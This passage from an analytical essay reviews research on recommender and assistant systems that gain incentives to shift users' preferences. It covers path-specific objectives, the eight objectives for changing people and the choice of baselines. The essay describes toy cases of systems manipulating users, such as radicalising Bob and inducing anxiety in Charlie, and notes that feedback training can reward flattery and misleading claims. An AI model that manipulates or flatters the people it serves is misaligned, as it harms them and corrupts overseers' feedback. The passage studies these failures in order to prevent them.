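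It is hard to ensure that the prediction is about the original user. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies usually fit such models to past clicks, which already reflect how earlier posts changed people. Suppose the two-topic service has records of many feeds that each ran long enough for interest to settle. Feeds of only A got 0.30 clicks per item and feeds of only B got 0.15. A model fitted to these records could start from people's original interest of 0.2 and still predict 0.30 for a feed of only A, because such people ended up clicking that often. The service would then show only A.

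The diagram wouldn't show this, because it has the same arrows whichever records the company used. Kenton and colleagues propose asking whether the system would behave differently if people reacted differently to its posts. This system would, since the records would show fewer clicks on feeds of A if those feeds didn't raise people's interest. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing but the system's own decision rule depends on how the rest of the world works, and here the scoring rule also depends on it.

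Everitt and colleagues had warned about this problem and suggested training the prediction model on posts offered individually, so that earlier posts couldn't affect the clicks. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) is a forum post about an earlier version of the design. A commenter there replies that using one post per user would severely limit the data and might make recommendations much worse.

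### Leaving one route out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method removes the system's incentive to steer those beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to decide which beliefs are best.

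A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the score along every route except those through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer holds the delicate part at the value it would have had under a default action:

- ordinary score = score(action, delicate state after that action)
- path-specific score = score(action, delicate state after the default action)

If we treat interest in A as delicate and hold it at 0.2, people click on 10% of the items about A and 15% of those about B, so the two-topic service has the score

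- 0.10x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.15 − 0.05x

The best choice is x = 0, so the service drops A, and interest in A then falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The service no longer has an incentive to cause that fall, because it gains nothing from it and would have dropped A even if doing so had raised people's interest. It gets 0.15 clicks per item instead of the 0.30 it could have had.

The designer deliberately makes the same calculation as the reduced-form analyst, repeating the mistake Lucas warned about, so that the system won't exploit the effect the calculation leaves out. To forecast, a company still needs equations that include that effect, but it has to keep them out of the system's score.

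Sometimes accounting for the omitted effect would have protected people. For example, if people tire of A, a service that treats their interest as fixed at its starting level will show only A, which is the same mistake the reduced-form analyst made in that case.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate how such a system behaves with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way because it calculates its score as if the person were still on the path. If it pushes the person in by accident, however, it then takes the short way.

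A recommender could also exploit changes in interest that it didn't cause. Suppose the two-topic service resets the held value to people's current interest before each decision. If an outside event raised interest in A above 0.3, A would get more clicks than B, so the service would show only A and interest in A would climb to 0.6.

The method requires a good deal of causal knowledge. The designer has to know what affects what, observe at least part of the delicate state, and estimate how that state would have developed under the default. The designer can make this estimate by simulating a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its present value, which makes sense if little change is likely.

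Experiments can't supply all this knowledge when effects build up over several steps. Suppose good recommendations make people visit more often, and frequent visits change their tastes. The designer wants to count the first effect but not the second. The score then depends on how people would click if they visited more often but had the tastes of people who didn't, and no experiment can produce such people. Farquhar and colleagues say that a designer can calculate these effects in a simulator or approximate them with further assumptions, so the result will depend on how accurate the simulator or assumptions are.

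They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had favoured those that changed their readers. They removed changes in readers' interests from the score used for selection, but still counted changes in loyalty. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. None of them stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

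Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that a system is unlikely to do harm if it isn't trying to change that state. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also note that if the articles that most interest someone happen to be the ones that would radicalise them, a recommender could radicalise that person without any incentive to do so.

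Armstrong and Gorman raise a different objection to the version of the design in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). They imagine a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. A cheaper sword is just as good, but the player loses, decides that the mace must be better, and buys it. To prevent this, the designer scores the matching system on what the player would have bought with their original opinion of the weapons.

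But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace, and the designer hasn't held that knowledge fixed. In the records, players who learned to use maces bought them, so the system can predict the sale from the knowledge alone. It may then keep choosing the opponent with the mace. Training on the records can't correct this prediction, because they contain no players who learned to use the mace but still thought the weapons equally good.

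In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers behind the incentive test agreed that a system without a control incentive can still influence people as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman's point is stronger, since their system behaves as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Another commenter suggests also holding the player's knowledge fixed, which would deal with this example, but warns that each extra fixed variable makes the system less able to pursue its goal and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

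### Eight objectives for people who change

A designer who holds preferences at their starting values judges the outcome by people's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare this choice with seven others, using their model in which a person's standards can change. V(θ, t) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. The state θ* is one whose evaluations the designer has chosen to treat as correct.

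The table also applies each objective to the two-topic service. In these examples, click rates stand for people's evaluations, "inaction" means leaving A's share at 0.2, and interest settles in every case except the myopic one.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Share of A it chooses | Interest in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | sum of V(θₜ, t) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Myopic | V(θₜ, t) for the present step only | 0 | 0.1 |
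| Constrained real-time | sum of V(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would under inaction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Final | sum of V(θ_H, t) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Initial | sum of V(θ₀, t) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Natural shifts | sum over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × V(θ, t) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Privileged | sum of V(θ*, t) | 0 if interest in state θ* is below 0.3, 1 if above | 0.1 or 0.6 |
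| ParetoUD | no single sum: every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The real-time objective made it worthwhile to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though it seems reasonable to judge each step by the preferences people have as they live through it. The myopic version removes the reward for long-term plans, both harmful ones like this and useful ones, but still favours clickbait. The constrained version rules out all influence, which leaves the system with nothing to do in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. The two-topic service would have to keep A at 20% of the feed, the share that gets the fewest clicks.

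The argument for final evaluations is that people often understand things better in hindsight. However, the system can then do anything to people as long as they end up approving of it. With the real-time objective, converting Bob increased the total reward only from the third step. With the final objective, the converted Bob also judges the first step, so converting him increases the total reward even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate a reply after reading it, when any flattery or misleading claim has already had its effect.

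A system that optimizes for people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. Suppose a company first measures Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The system's best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to revive his interest if he ever loses it. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

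Satisfying someone's initial preferences can also require changing them. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 under his initial preferences, but the anxious Charlie rates the same result at −5.

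The natural-shifts objective uses the preferences people would have developed without the system. It avoids some lock-in, because if Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories by himself, the objective reflects that. However, it can't reward the system for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. If someone would have taken up gambling without the system, the system would be rewarded for serving that preference. The objective also doesn't rule out harmful influence. Charlie would have gone on wanting two units of water, so the assistant would still make him anxious.

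With a privileged objective, the designer picks one version of the person as the judge, perhaps a well-informed version free of certain biases. The outcome depends on that choice, and as the cases of Bob and Diana showed, the designer can't get it from a formula. Charlie's case is a problem here too, because if the designer picks Charlie's original self as the judge, the assistant will change him into someone else.

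The last objective, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come to exist rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues point out that the other seven objectives can all leave some version of the person worse off than if the system had never existed.

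The drawback is that the system may do nothing. In the two-topic example, people with an interest of 0.6 would veto any cut in A's share, and people with an interest of 0.1 would veto any increase, so only inaction passes, as with Bob and Diana. The service could drop A if B were popular enough for every version of its users to prefer it. Carroll and colleagues say that when no action passes, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

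These are toy examples with invented scores, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Another limitation is that all eight objectives evaluate what happens to a person but not how the person's preferences changed. This matters because someone might be happy to learn to love chess from a good teacher but resent acquiring the same taste through a trick. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate the change itself, which would bring the model closer to the ordinary meaning of manipulation.

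### Natural compared with what?

Both "natural" preferences and "inaction" depend on a baseline, an account of what would have happened without the system. The two-topic service has to show something, so its designer has to choose a default feed. If the service then maximises clicks as calculated from the interests people would have had under that default, the choice of default determines the outcome.

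| Default feed | Interest in A under the default | Click rate on A | What the service shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 0.10 | 5% | only B |
| The old feed, 20% A | 0.20 | 10% | only B |
| Half A, half B | 0.35 | 17.5% | only A |

Of the three defaults, only half and half leads the service to triple people's interest in A, even though it may sound like the most neutral.

The equations don't determine which default is natural. A chronological feed is an obvious candidate for a social network, but it depends on whom people follow, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had changed whom they follow. Carroll and colleagues call the default in their clickbait example somewhat arbitrary. They chose news because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it. Choosing a default, even by leaving a setting unchanged, is a value judgement about which influences on people to accept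 as background and which to hold the system accountable for.

Carroll and colleagues reply that a baseline is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be more careful about influence when a baseline is especially hard to define. That seems like good advice, but it won't settle a dispute between two companies that have each chosen the baseline that suits them.

### What a company could change

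One practical option is to ask people for considered judgements, such as whether they are glad they saw something, instead of counting clicks. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological feed and also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. Ranking this way reduced anger and partisanship, but may have shown readers more tweets that agreed with their own views.

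The answers depend on when the company asks. People who answer after months of using a service judge it by their final preferences, and those it has misled may rate it highly, as Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggested. If the company asks new users instead, it learns their initial preferences but risks lock-in. It could ask at both times and have someone review cases where the answers conflict.

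A company might also prefer to add such judgements to engagement and not replace it. In that case a small weight may achieve nothing. Suppose people say in advance that they don't want more of A, and the service deducts c from its score for each item about A:

- score per item = 0.15 − 0.10x + 0.25x² − cx

A feed of only A scores 0.30 − c, a feed of only B scores 0.15, and every mixture scores less than the better of the two, so the service will show only A until c exceeds 0.15. With a deduction of 0.14, the company could truthfully say that it takes its users' judgements into account, even though its feed would not have changed.

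Users could also control the system directly, for instance by setting a maximum share for A or turning off personalisation. A limit that the system must obey protects people without requiring a model of their preferences. It stops protecting them if the company rewards the system for getting people to raise the limit, because the system can then score higher by changing what they ask for. Path-specific objectives need a record of people's original preferences, which is hard to infer from one person's clicks. The settings people choose when they join could help provide that record.

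Cen and colleagues' music experiment suggested that people are willing to use controls they think will work. But most people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had not been using X's chronological feed, so an optional control may not reach most users. Control also doesn't settle which of a user's wishes should count, since Alice's ban on unhealthy food and her later order to ignore it were both attempts to control her assistant.

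The most direct option is to keep engagement out of training, for example by having paid raters judge posts or replies. Changes in a user's opinions then can't affect the score. But raters know less about what suits a particular person, and the system gets no signal when people grow tired of what it shows them. The system can still change people as a side effect, as the two-topic service does when it drops A.

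The commercial cost of moving away from engagement is uncertain. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings barely changed the time people spent on each platform. But they rearranged or added to feeds that the platforms' own algorithms had produced, so training without engagement from the start might cost more.

The company would also have to ignore engagement when choosing between finished versions, since an A/B test can favour the version that changed its users the most. It could still monitor engagement for signs of trouble, such as people leaving, but it would sometimes have to launch the version that got fewer clicks.
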